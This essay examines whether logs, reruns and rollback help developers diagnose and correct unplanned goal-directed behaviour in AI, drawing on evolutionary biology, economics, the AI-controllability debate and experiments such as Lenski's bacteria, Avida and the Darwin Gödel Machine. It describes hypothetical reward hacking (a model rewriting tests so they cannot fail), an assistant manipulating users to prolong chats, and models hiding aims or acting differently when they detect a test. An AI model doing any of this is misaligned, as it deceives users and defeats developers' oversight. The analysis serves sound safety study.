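# Records, reruns and rollback in AI development: how far they help to diagnose and correct emergent agency

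## What do evolution, markets and AI development each leave on record?

In a selection process, variants arise, some persist or multiply more than others, and the survivors shape the next round. A variant can be an organism, a company's way of doing things or an AI model. Biological evolution is the standard example, and economists have long treated market competition as another. The development of artificial intelligence (AI) also fits the description. Evolution left patchy traces and nobody can run it again, whereas AI developers work with digital files, which they can in principle log, copy and restore. This difference matters most when an AI system starts to pursue goals that nobody designed into it, because people then want to know where the behaviour came from and how to change it.

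### The three parts of a selection process

The usual definition of natural selection comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin, who set out three conditions in 1970. Boudry and Friederich's philosophical paper on AI, *The Selfish Machine?*, restates them: individuals in a population differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in those respects. These conditions can be called variation, differential copying and retention for short. In living things, mutation and sexual recombination supply the variation and genes retain it, but the definition doesn't require these particular mechanisms.

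Economists adopted the scheme early. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that economists can predict which kinds of firm will prevail even if the firms don't know how to maximise profit. Firms that lose money disappear, whatever the reasoning behind their choices. He compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation and positive profit to natural selection. In his illustration, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer could easily mistake them for good planners.

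Nelson and Winter (1982) argue in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* that what a firm retains from year to year is largely its routines, the regular patterns of activity by which its staff get things done. The book made routines the central concept of evolutionary economics.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, identifies variation, inheritance and selection in AI development: systems differ in their algorithms, data and computing power, developers adapt new systems from old ones, and more accurate or cheaper systems tend to displace the rest. Some AI research follows this pattern literally. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 project in which AI agents (programs that let a model take actions over many steps) edit their own code, test the results and carry the successful changes into the next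 generation.

### Three levels of selection in AI

Selection acts on AI in three places: inside a model during training, among the versions a developer has made, and among the products on the market.

The models behind today's chatbots consist of weights, often hundreds of billions of numbers, that determine how a model responds to an input. Training adjusts the weights in small steps using gradient descent, which calculates the direction of change for each weight that would improve the model's score on some objective, then moves the weight slightly that way. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes this as the most salient selection pressure in building the most powerful systems. The comparison with evolution is loose for the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, because there is one set of weights and no population.

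It fits reinforcement learning much better. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and training changes the weights so that highly rewarded outputs become more likely. The attempts are the variants, and the weights retain what earned reward. Suppose a model makes eight attempts to repair a faulty program, and an attempt is rewarded if the program then passes its tests. Five attempts fail, two repair the fault, and one rewrites the tests so that they cannot fail. All three passing attempts earn the reward, so the model becomes somewhat more likely both to repair faults and to tamper with tests.

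Two kinds of file can record this. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. A transcript is a record of one episode of the model's work, including its inputs, outputs, tool calls (such as requests to run a program or fetch a web page) and any reasoning it wrote down. In the example, a transcript would show the tampering, and a series of checkpoints would hold the weights from before and after the model developed the habit.

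Developers then train several candidates with different data or reward rules, test them, drop most and build on the one they prefer. A variant's lineage is the chain of parents from which it descends through copied weights, code or training data. Users and companies choose among the finished products, and a product that sells well funds its successor and attracts imitators. An AI ecosystem consists of the models, agents, developers and users that together copy, alter and choose AI versions.

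In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who holds that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, and that whole systems face no survival pressure. This describes training well, but it describes the market less well because companies withdraw products that customers abandon.

### Recording, repeating and returning

Three abilities separate these processes for anyone who wants to explain an outcome afterwards.

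| | Recording every variant | Repeating the process | Returning to an earlier state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Fossils preserve a small, uneven sample | Out of reach in nature | Extinct species stay extinct |
| Markets | Accounts, patents and trading data survive; much working practice never reaches paper | No second run under the same conditions | A firm can revive an old policy, but not its old rivals, staff and customers |
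| AI development | Possible in principle for weights, code, data and transcripts | Possible in principle from a saved state | Possible in principle while someone keeps the files |

The fossil record consists mostly of hard parts that were buried quickly. The oldest known bat skeletons, about 52 million years old, already have wings, so palaeontologists have to infer the steps by which the ancestors of bats evolved flight. Skeletons also preserve little evidence of behaviour.

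Firms write a great deal down, but Nelson and Winter argued that organisations "remember by doing" and that written files could never hold all of what a firm knows. Much skill is tacit, meaning that the person who has it cannot fully explain it; someone can memorise the instructions for landing an aeroplane and still be unable to land one. Even where a firm could document a routine, continuing to perform it is often a cheaper way to preserve it. When the firm closes, its routines stop, and any files that survive hold only part of what it knew.

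Hoetker and Agarwal (2007), in *Death Hurts, But It Isn't Fatal*, looked for that loss in the hard disk industry. A patent stays public after its owner shuts down, so a fall in citations by other firms after the closure would suggest that the patent had left out something useful. In their statistical model, the average patent lost about 0.05 citations a year once its owner had left the industry, a fall of 9 percent. The drop was steeper for older firms, for inventions that drew on the firm's own earlier work, and for those with many inventors, where one would expect the most unwritten know-how. Each additional inventor was associated with 3.4 percent more citations while the firm was active and 1.6 percent fewer after it had left.

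Citations are an indirect measure, and the loss of working habits is only inferred from them. Rivals may also have taken a closure as a sign that the technology was out of date, though that would not easily explain why the drop varied between patents of the same firm. The 9 percent drop is also modest. Prairietek made disk drives for only five years, yet one of its patents gathered 106 citations in the eight years after it left the industry.

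Losing the record of failures also makes it harder to explain why the survivors succeeded. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is level with the other player again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, through luck alone. So a firm's survival for a century is no evidence of skill unless we know how many firms started and what risks they took. Likewise, someone who has only the best of many candidate AI versions cannot tell whether a trait helped it win or merely happened to be present.

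Repeating the process would settle many such questions, but markets are hard to repeat. Alchian pointed out that conditions keep changing, so a firm cannot cleanly compare the result of what it did with the result of what it might have done. Biologists can partly get around this problem with laboratory populations of microbes, by thawing frozen ancestors and letting them evolve again. Economists have no similar method, and the dispute over the 2010 Flash Crash, a sudden fall and recovery of American share prices, illustrates that better data are no substitute.

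AI developers start from a much better position. Copying a model's weights preserves what the model can do, including abilities nobody can put into words. Nelson and Winter remarked in a footnote that a complex machine may embody something like tacit knowledge, because it does its job and nobody can explain how. A model is a machine of that sort, and it is easy to copy, but the weights don't include an explanation of how it works.

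AI lineages are harder to record than the table suggests, for two reasons. First, AI systems pass on what they learn. A copied model keeps all the effects of the original's training, whereas an animal's offspring do not inherit what it learned. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, lists this inheritance among the reasons why AI could evolve faster than organisms. It also means that a record naming only a model's parents would omit much of what shaped the model. Second, Boudry and Friederich observe that AI developers borrow so freely from one another, especially where companies publish their models, that lines of descent become hard to separate. A laboratory that logged everything it did could therefore still have only a partial record of its models' ancestry.

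### Blind selection and the breeder

Hendrycks argued from the evolutionary comparison that competition will favour selfish AIs, because natural selection usually favours selfish organisms. Boudry and Friederich answer that Lewontin's conditions leave open who or what does the selecting. In the wild nobody does, and traits that serve an organism's own survival and reproduction tend to spread, but a dog breeder decides which animals reproduce and can select for meekness. Biologists commonly define domestication by this control of reproduction, and by that definition present AI systems are domesticated, since people decide which ones to build and release. They caution that domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and that AI systems would become feral if they copied themselves without supervision.

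The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels draw the same distinction but call the two cases the "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios, as Boudry notes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* They are less reassured by it. Farmers bred animals for traits that did not help the animals escape control, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which might help it escape, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry add in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeders of complex AI will have to judge it by its outward behaviour, and that such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry calls this "probably true, and not without risk", but replies that breeders worked in the same ignorance for millennia. That is true, but some of the potato varieties they bred turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again,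 an example Boudry himself gives in his paper with Friederich.

A breeder who sees only outward traits gets the trait he selected along with whatever came attached to it, and he may also be measuring the wrong trait. Lo and Zhao work this out in a simple model in which each individual takes one of two actions, the first succeeds with probability p, and those who choose wrongly leave no offspring. The population grows fastest when the share f choosing the first action equals p. Any other share lowers expected logarithmic growth per generation by p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f)). If the evaluator aims at some other value, the search converges on that value, and generating more variants gets it there sooner. The measured score improves throughout, so a developer with perfect logs of the scores would see only progress, even though the true loss never reaches zero. Natural selection acts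 on real outcomes and can eventually correct the population, perhaps slowly.

### Where emergent agency can sit

Emergent agency is goal-directed behaviour that appears in a system, or in a group of systems, without anyone designing it in. This definition leaves aside whether a machine wants anything. Boudry thinks that current models do not, and that a language model which seems to deceive is reproducing human patterns and has no interests of its own at stake. He grants that the appearance alone can be worrying. A system that keeps working towards an outcome nobody chose needs explaining whether or not it wants anything.

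Such behaviour may arise in one model, like the habit of tampering with tests, and then the place to look is its weights and training transcripts. It may also arise in a system of models. Many AI products now combine dozens of models that start up for one task and then stop. Drexler sees this as a reason to doubt that such products contain a unified agent, but a goal could persist in the notes the models leave for one another, even if no model's weights change. Or the behaviour may arise across a whole AI ecosystem. Suppose users stay longest with companion apps that discourage them from logging off, and rival companies copy whatever keeps users longest. After a few rounds of copying, the apps work steadily to hold people's attention, though no company planned it, and the evidence is scattered across the sales figures and design decisions of several firms.

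Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want risk assessments to examine the agentic system around a model as well as the model itself. Archives should cover both too, because a company that saved every checkpoint but discarded its agents' shared notes could restore any model it had trained and still be unable to tell where a goal came from.

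## Why might digital records make unplanned agency easier to correct?

A company that had archived everything, its agents' shared notes included, would still have work to do before it could correct a behaviour nobody designed. The optimistic case for digital records has six premises:

1. Developers record every variant.
2. They can repeat a training run or an agent's actions.
3. They can restore earlier versions.
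4. These abilities reveal why a behaviour arose.
5. People who know the cause can redesign the system so that the behaviour stops.
6. Somebody with the power to make that change makes it.

A developer with access to a system can record its runs, repeat them and restore earlier versions, largely by paying for storage and computing time. Finding a cause and designing a remedy take understanding, and whether anyone then acts depends on incentives. Success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next. Doctors can have every scan of a patient and still have no diagnosis, and they can diagnose Huntington's disease from a blood test without being able to cure it. A firm may understand a fault perfectly and still leave it alone because the repair would cost more than the complaints.

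A chain of premises like this is weaker than it looks. If each premise had a 90 percent chance of holding once the ones before it held, all six would hold only 53 percent of the time. These numbers are illustrative, and the result is too low in one respect, because some corrections skip a step. For example, a developer can replace a misbehaving version with the previous one without knowing what went wrong.

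### Auditing an algorithm

One careful version of the case concerns discrimination. An employer who turns down an applicant may hide the reason or not know it, and nobody can repeat the interview with a different applicant and an interviewer who has forgotten the first one. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020) argue in *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* that algorithms can make bias easier to find, because people building one must specify far more than they usually do when making a decision, including the outcome it will predict and the data it will learn from.

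Suppose a firm trains a hiring algorithm to predict which applicants its managers will rate highly, and the managers underrate women. An auditor who has the training data and the objective can see that the algorithm was trained to predict managers' ratings, retrain it to predict sales figures instead, and count how many more women it selects. The auditor can also change one line of an application and submit it again. None of this works if the firm has thrown the data away or won't disclose the objective, so the argument depends on laws and regulations that make firms keep such records and open them to scrutiny. Kleinberg and colleagues also grant that algorithms, as organisations use them today, can increase the risk of discrimination.

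Human decisions are somewhat easier to audit than this contrast suggests. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical method for detecting "unjustified" disparities, such as a pattern of hiring that favours one group over similarly qualified members of another. The method applies to both managers and algorithms, and it doesn't depend on anyone's intent. With an algorithm, an auditor can also change one part of the process, run it again and see whether the disparity goes away.

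Discrimination is a favorable case for the optimists, though, because the auditor knows in advance what kind of wrong to look for and roughly how to measure it. With emergent agency, nobody chose the goal, and the developers may not think to measure it until a user complains.

### Experiments that nobody can do on a brain

Nora Belrose, an interpretability researcher (someone who studies what a network's weights make it do), has made a much broader case, first in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), an essay against a moratorium on AI research. Belrose starts from the observation that hardly anyone gets a complex system right at the first attempt, so success depends on a feedback loop in which people notice bad behaviour, choose a correction and apply it.

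Belrose argues that people have very limited means of observing and changing the brains of children and pets. A human brain has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, and electrodes reach only a tiny fraction of them. Parents have to work from outside, through example, reward and punishment, and children often do the opposite of what their parents intended. Developers, by contrast, can read and overwrite every weight in a neural network, and they can run gradient descent towards any criterion they specify. Belrose therefore calls AI systems "white boxes", an engineering term for devices whose insides are open to view.

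She argued that if a model were secretly planning to kill its user, training would almost surely make the plotting less likely. Her reasons were that gradient descent would adjust the computation behind the plan, that it tends to favour the simplest solution that scores well, and that the plan would do nothing to earn human approval.

Belrose and Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, developed the argument in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent. In a passage that Byrnes (2023) quotes in order to dispute it in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, they point out that researchers can try many interventions on an AI and reset its memories each time. This makes the experiments "perfectly reproducible" and prevents the AI from adapting to what the experimenters are doing. Psychologists can't reset a volunteer's memories,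 so taking part in one experiment affects how the volunteer responds to the next.

All this helps only if lessons from one version still apply to the next. Some researchers fear a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly leap ahead and the methods that controlled earlier versions fail. They usually cite humans as a precedent, because our species built a technological civilisation very quickly by evolutionary standards. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes that leap to a peculiarity of evolution. Almost everything an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies, and humans leapt ahead once culture let them pass on some of what they had learned.

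Pope roughly estimates that a brain updating twice a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution takes to make one. Without culture, most of that learning is lost between generations. If culture preserves only a ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, it still advances about 100,000 times faster than genes do. Developers don't train a model through billions of steps, then delete it and keep one small adjustment, so Pope sees no comparable store of lost learning for AI to recover.

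He accepts that progress could still become very fast if AIs contribute to AI research or look for their own training data. But both already happen in some form, and he thinks they probably leave room for trial and correction. This is a reasonable answer to one argument from evolution, though it doesn't show that developers will run the trials in time or that they could learn from a trial why a behaviour arose.

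### Correcting a model without explaining it

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism about advanced AI, replied that having a model's weights is a reason for hope but falls far short of understanding what goes on inside it. Research on reading the weights moves slowly. He also worried that people who begin to understand how a model works will see ways to make it more capable before they see how to make it safe. If some of them act on this, the safety work has to catch up with a stronger system. First theories also tend to fail when conditions change. Newton's mechanics had passed a great many tests before physicists found that it broke down at high energies. They had time to repair it, but Soares doubts that people would get a second attempt with an AI much more capable than they are.

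Byrnes tried to state what everybody in the dispute should accept. Anyone who trains a language model can view all its weights and run gradient descent on them, which nobody can do even with a mouse's brain. But if the model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt, a satisfying explanation of why it didn't answer "banana" might take decades of work. By contrast, if an aeroplane tends to pitch left in unusually low air pressure, its designers can probably work out why fairly quickly. The estimate of decades may prove too high, as one reader objected, but models are still hard to explain. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has access to some of the strongest models in existence, yet his *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025) describes something happening inside such systems "which we can neither fully explain or predict".

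Pope told Soares that by "white box" he meant that adjusting a system's internals directly gives better control than working on it from outside, even for someone who doesn't know how the system works. He said the term had almost nothing to do with interpretability. Belrose agreed. She said that running gradient descent on a network costs almost nothing, and she thought it sufficient to make AI safe enough, with interpretability as a welcome extra. She added that even developers who could change only a model's prompts would be in a better position than people dealing with other people, because they could run so many controlled experiments.

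For much of the exchange, the two sides were therefore addressing different questions. Soares and Byrnes asked whether anyone can explain what a model does, while Belrose and Pope asked whether developers can change it. Belrose's wording added to the confusion, since her essay had said that people can "analyze and manipulate" these programs however they want at essentially no cost, which is true of manipulating them but not of analysing them, which takes specialists months.

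In terms of the six premises, Belrose and Pope go straight from access to correction, skipping diagnosis. Developers do the same whenever they train a model out of an unwanted behavior, but this works only as well as the score they train on. Lo and Zhao's result that a search converges on its evaluator's target applies to corrective training as much as to the training that caused the problem.

Another objection is that training may not remove a goal that doesn't lower a model's score. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* argues that a capable model with an aim unrelated to human welfare might work out that high scores serve that aim. Gradient descent would then make the model better at scoring well and leave the aim unchanged. Belrose assumes that training will remove a secret goal because it adds nothing to performance, whereas on the opposing view the goal drives the good performance.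 Which view is right may well vary from case to case, and a developer who sees only rising scores cannot tell the cases apart. The same critique adds that experiments can't reveal every problem in advance, because a sufficiently capable model may recognise a simulated world and behave differently in the real one.

Belrose gave the brain's innate reward system as an example of shaping motives without understanding them. It alters the brain's circuits by fairly simple rules, and it dependably gives people empathy for friends and an instinct to care for their children. Byrnes objected that nobody knows what those rules are. He guesses that the ones behind compassion would fill only a few hundred lines of code, but that is little help to people who don't know them. The example does show that motives can be instilled without being understood, but evolution produced those rules over a very long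 time, during which variants that failed died out.

The two sides also had different kinds of AI in mind. Soares was thinking of AI far more capable than people, and Byrnes of AI that keeps learning as it works, as a brain does. Once such a system learns something new, its weights have changed, and earlier experiments no longer describe it exactly. Belrose replied that researchers can make the learning part of the experiment and watch what the system becomes in various surroundings. That seems right for short periods of learning, but Byrnes had in mind something closer to years on the job, and researchers can't test every course that learning might take in advance. Byrnes found many of the optimists' claims, and some of the pessimists', plausible for AI trained much as language models were in 2023.

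### An assistant that prolongs its conversations

Imagine a company that trains an assistant only to answer questions. After an update, the average conversation grows from four exchanges to seven. Although nobody asked it to, the assistant now holds back part of an answer and offers it in the next message, and it raises a new subject when users say goodbye. Suppose also that the company has ideal access, meaning it has kept every checkpoint and transcript, can repeat training runs exactly, and can load old versions without trouble.

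The transcripts show that the habit went from rare to common after the update. Engineers go back to the checkpoint from just before the update and repeat the last stage of training, changing only the reward. The original reward came from users' ratings of whole conversations, and people who stayed longer tended to give higher ratings. The repeat uses ratings of the first answer alone, and the habit does not appear. Meanwhile, the company gives its customers the previous version, and conversations shrink back to four exchanges.

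The engineers now know that rating whole conversations made the difference, but they still don't know what the model learned from those ratings. It may have learned a couple of stock moves that happened to please people, such as leaving an answer unfinished. Or it may have acquired a general tendency to keep people talking by any available means, which would be emergent agency. To find out, they can load a copy of the updated version, block the stock moves and see what it does. If it starts making small mistakes that users have to write back and correct, the general tendency looks more likely. If it does nothing of that kind, it probably learned only the stock moves, at least judging by the situations the engineers thought to try. Techniques for reading the model's weights might answer the question sooner, if they are good enough.

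The company could then try to correct the problem by rating only first answers. That would remove the reward for prolonging conversations, but it would also remove the reward for patience with someone who needs six exchanges to understand a tax form. Belrose's more direct approach is to score every conversation for needless prolonging and use gradient descent to lower the score. This requires no theory of what went wrong, but it requires a scorer who can tell when prolonging is needless. If the scorer recognises only unfinished answers, training will remove those and may leave the small mistakes in place. The company wants conversations to last as long as the user needs, but it can't measure that directly.

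Suppose the engineers solve this too and have a corrected version ready. Longer conversations may have raised subscription renewals, and the manager who approves releases may have a renewals target to meet. Byrnes is pessimistic even if controlling AI has an easy technical solution, because people might not use it. He was writing about AI systems taking over from humanity, and his reasons include competition and poor coordination, but here a sales target could be enough to keep the uncorrected assistant in use. The engineers have the evidence but may have no authority over the release, and the customers, who might well prefer the corrected version, don't know it exists.

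## What have selection experiments with full records shown?

No developer has the ideal access of that imaginary company, but a few research projects have come close. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski began an experiment in which researchers regularly freeze samples of evolving bacteria. Avida is a simulated world in which small computer programs copy themselves and compete, and researchers can trace every ancestor of any program in it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of self-editing coding agents, has public logs. In each case researchers used the records to work out how a new ability had arisen. These abilities were not goals, so the cases are weak evidence of how easily anyone could diagnose emergent agency, but they give some idea of how much work it takes to find a cause from the records.

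### Bacteria that began to eat citrate

Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestor. Every day a researcher moves a hundredth of each population into fresh liquid, where it grows back in about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations, or roughly eleven weeks, the researchers freeze a sample of each population at −80 °C. The frozen bacteria stay alive, so researchers can compare an ancestor with its descendants or let it evolve again.

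The liquid contains a little glucose, which the bacteria eat, and about twelve times as many molecules of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) traces the citrate to a recipe from the 1940s, whose inventor added it because it helped penicillin kill bacteria. For more than 30,000 generations, none of the twelve populations evolved a way to use the citrate.

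On 25 January 2003 a researcher noticed that one flask was unusually cloudy, which meant it held more bacteria than the glucose could support. A first check found only *E. coli*, but all earlier cases had come from contamination, so Lenski's laboratory threw the population away. In March the laboratory restarted the population from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. Within three weeks the flask turned cloudy again, and this time tests showed that descendants of the original strain were growing on citrate.

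A frozen sample had saved what Blount calls the most dramatic change in the experiment up to then. Citrate eaters already made up about 1 percent of the restored sample, so a laboratory that wanted to get rid of them would have had to go back further than the last sample from before the flask turned cloudy.

To find out how much further, Blount and his colleagues tested 1,280 clones, each grown from a single cell, from seven frozen samples. They found no citrate eaters up to generation 31,000, about 0.5 percent at 31,500 and 19 percent at 32,500, before the fall to 1 percent at 33,000. The ability had existed for about seven months before anyone could see it. The early citrate eaters grew so poorly on citrate that their rivals could still outcompete them for glucose.

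The samples showed fairly closely when the change happened, but not why it took so long. Perhaps it needed a single, extremely rare mutation that could have occurred at any time, or perhaps earlier mutations had first made it possible. If only the rare mutation mattered, bacteria from every period should be equally likely to produce citrate eaters when they evolve again, but if earlier mutations were needed, later bacteria should do so more often. Blount, Borland and Lenski tested this with three sets of replays, published in 2008.

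| How the bacteria evolved again | Replays | Citrate eaters | Earliest generation that produced one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily transfers for about 3,700 generations | 72 | 4 | 30,500 |
| On citrate plates for 59 days | 340 | 5 | 32,000 |
| On citrate plates for 45 days, with many more cells | 2,800 | 8 | 20,000 |

None of the 852 replays that began with bacteria from before generation 20,000 produced a citrate eater. To test whether this was luck, the researchers shuffled the successes among the replays a million times and counted how often the shuffled successes fell as late as the real ones. The probabilities were 0.0085, 0.0007 and 0.08 for the three sets of replays, and less than 1 in 10,000 for all three combined. A general rise in the mutation rate could have produced the same pattern, so they also measured the rate of an unrelated mutation. It was practically the same in the ancestor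 and the later bacteria, so some earlier change had made this particular ability easier to evolve.

Even the clones known to be capable of evolving the ability to eat citrate did so only about once in 1.5 trillion cell divisions. A researcher who ran a single replay would almost certainly have seen no citrate eaters and might have concluded that the ability was a fluke. Repeated AI training runs also differ, so a single rerun can mislead in the same way.

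### Nine years from the trait to its mechanism

The replays showed that history mattered, but not which past events made the difference. In *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012) read the genomes of 29 clones from different periods. All nine clones that could eat citrate carried at least two side-by-side copies of a stretch of 2,933 DNA letters, and none of the other twenty did. The stretch includes the gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell. That gene is normally off when oxygen is present, but the duplication had placed one copy behind a promoter, a kind of genetic switch, that stays on in oxygen.

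A difference that all the citrate eaters share might still be a coincidence, so the researchers tested whether it caused the trait. They inserted the new switch in front of the gene in a late clone that couldn't eat citrate, and it began to grow on citrate, though very weakly. They also collected 13 bacteria that descended from a citrate eater but could no longer eat citrate, and all 13 had lost the duplication. Extra copies explained how the weak early trait became strong. A late clone that received many copies grew about as well on citrate as the bacteria of generation 33,000.

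They then put the same copies into the ancestor and into clones from three lineages that had coexisted in the flask. Only the clone from the lineage that had given rise to the citrate eaters grew well. The other clones and the ancestor grew slowly and erratically, so strong growth also depended on earlier mutations. These were harder to find. Blount and colleagues suspected a gene called *arcB*, but they repeatedly failed to move its old and new versions between strains. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* has since connected part of this genetic preparation to citrate synthase, the enzyme with which cells make citrate. Yet in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) said the full set of events that made the trait possible was still unknown.

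The laboratory confirmed the trait in April 2003 but did not publish the mechanism until September 2012, although it had the necessary samples throughout. At first it lacked affordable whole-genome sequencing, and then it needed a series of experiments to identify which mutations contributed to the trait.

Blount and colleagues examined 19 of the citrate eaters that arose in the replays. All had mutations affecting the same transporter gene, but the mutations differed. Eight had duplications that resembled the original, no two with the same boundaries. In six, a mobile piece of DNA had inserted itself next to the gene and switched it on. A rerun can therefore reproduce a behaviour by a different mechanism, in which case somebody who studied only the rerun would get the details of the original wrong.

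Some microbiologists think the preparatory mutations get too much credit and attribute the long wait to the conditions of the experiment. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, acknowledge that no second population has acquired the trait in another twenty years, but write that this gives an "impression" about the route to it. In the replays, later bacteria had an advantage over earlier ones under the same conditions, which is hard to explain unless the bacteria themselves had changed. The replays can't show how long the wait would have been under quite different conditions.

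### Programs with a complete family tree

In Avida, researchers can change one line of a program to make the kind of swap that failed with *arcB*. Each digital organism is a loop of instructions that a simulated processor carries out in order. There are 26 possible kinds of instruction. Copying errors occasionally change, add or remove an instruction. A program that performs certain logical operations on numbers gets more processing time, so it can copy itself faster.

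Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, began with a 50-instruction program that could copy itself but perform no logical operation. They rewarded nine operations and gave the largest reward for EQU, which compares two strings of 32 ones and zeros and marks the positions where they match. The shortest program they could write for EQU had 19 instructions, and no single mutation of the starting program could produce even the simplest of the nine operations. EQU nevertheless evolved in 23 of 50 populations.

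In the population the researchers studied most closely, EQU appeared 111 mutational steps after the ancestor. They had every program along the way, so they could run each one and compare it with its parent. Of the 111 steps, 45 improved the program's rate of reproduction, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it.

They then took the first program that performed EQU, which had 60 instructions, and replaced one instruction at a time with a blank that does nothing. In 35 cases, the program could no longer perform EQU. Only one mutation separated this program from its parent, which couldn't perform EQU, so comparing the two would have identified only one of the 35 necessary instructions. Most of the 35 also served simpler operations that had evolved earlier.

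The mutation just before EQU disabled one of the simplest operations and cut the program's fitness by more than half, and only two programs ever carried it in that form. To test whether EQU depended on this mutation or the mutation was an accident that persisted only because EQU's reward was so large, the researchers reversed it in the first program that performed EQU. EQU disappeared, which showed that the mutation was essential to EQU one step later, despite being very harmful when it occurred.

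They repeated the test in the other populations. The mutation immediately before EQU had been harmful in five of the 23, and reversing it eliminated EQU in three of those five but not in the other two. The family tree showed the same pattern in all five, a harmful mutation followed immediately by EQU, so they needed the reversals to distinguish the mutations EQU depended on from those that merely happened to precede it.

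Removing one part at a time from a system with backups will make some important parts look useless. When the researchers replaced one instruction at a time in one evolved program, it seemed to need only 17 instructions for EQU, two fewer than the shortest program they had written. Closer inspection showed that when one instruction was missing, another could take over.

A single family tree can also make an intermediate step seem more necessary than it was. To test this, Lenski and colleagues ran new populations in 36 environments, each with no reward for one or two of the simpler operations. EQU evolved in 124 of 360 populations, or 34 percent, compared with 46 percent when every operation earned a reward. It evolved at least once in every environment. Complex operations did build on simpler ones that selection favoured, but no particular one or pair had to be rewarded for EQU to evolve.

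These tests were practical because the programs were tiny and a computer could check exactly whether each one performed EQU. A language model is much larger, and a single training step can change most of its weights. There is also no exact check for whether an assistant tends to prolong conversations. Even so, Avida is probably the fairest example of what full records could offer, because its records were complete and experiments took few resources.

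### Coding agents that edit themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine is closer to the AI systems that people use. Each agent combines a language model with code that gives the model tools and a way of working. The agents edit only this code, and the model's weights stay fixed. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with one simple agent that could run commands and edit files, and the system produced one new agent in each of 80 rounds.

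In a typical round, the system picks a parent from its archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. A language model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes an improvement. The parent then writes the improvement into its own code, and the system tests the resulting child. The system discards children that can no longer edit code. It adds the others to the archive even if they score badly, since a poor agent may have better descendants.

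The best score rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks from real software projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages. Zhang and colleagues also tested two reduced versions of the system on SWE-bench. The best score was 39 percent when the original agent did all the editing, and 23 percent when the system kept no archive and always built on its latest working agent.

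Zhang and colleagues count the traceability of self-modifications among their safety precautions, since the family tree's saved chain of code changes can help people find where an agent began to cheat on its test. A later system of the same kind, the Huxley–Gödel Machine, also uses lineage to guide its search, choosing parents by how well their descendants do.

### Did the failures guide the changes?

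The scores could have risen from 20 to 50 percent because the agents learned from their failures and fixed what had gone wrong, or because the system made many changes of mixed quality and built on the ones that happened to work. The logs contain the failed task, the proposed improvement and the child's results, in that order. This seems to support the first, more obvious explanation, but it also fits the second.

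He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, found a way to use the public logs to test whether a failure guides the change that follows it. If it does, the child should repair that failure more often than it repairs its parent's other failures. Those other failures can serve as a control group because, when the Darwin Gödel Machine used a failed task as a prompt, it drew the task at random from all those the parent had failed. Without random selection, the failures that prompted changes might have been easier or harder to repair than the rest.

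Suppose a parent failed 50 tasks, one of which prompted the change that produced its child, and the child solves five of them. If the choice of that task made no difference, it had a one in ten chance of being among the five. Adding up these chances over many modifications gives the number of repairs expected from luck alone.

Across six runs, He found 145 modifications in which the child worked and had attempted the task that prompted the change. The child repaired that task in 12 cases, against about 16.4 expected by chance. The repair rate was 8.3 percent for the tasks that prompted changes and 11.6 percent for the parents' other failures. This difference could be due to chance, since its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 8.2 points below to 2 points above. In the main SWE-bench run, none of the 23 eligible children repaired the task that prompted the change, against 2.8 expected.

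The test would have had an 89 percent chance of detecting an advantage of 8 percentage points, so a large effect is unlikely, but the test could have missed a small one.

A typical change in the main SWE-bench run repaired about seven of 58 tasks and broke about six. To see whether selection could turn such changes into a rising score, He simulated the SWE-bench runs with changes that were as likely to hurt as to help, using the system's own rules for choosing parents. The best agent in the simulated main run typically reached 51 percent, compared with 50 percent in the real run. The simulations of the two reduced versions reached 44 and 24 percent, compared with 39 and 23 percent in the real runs. Like Alchian's travellers, a line of successful agents can look well planned even when its success came mostly from selection.

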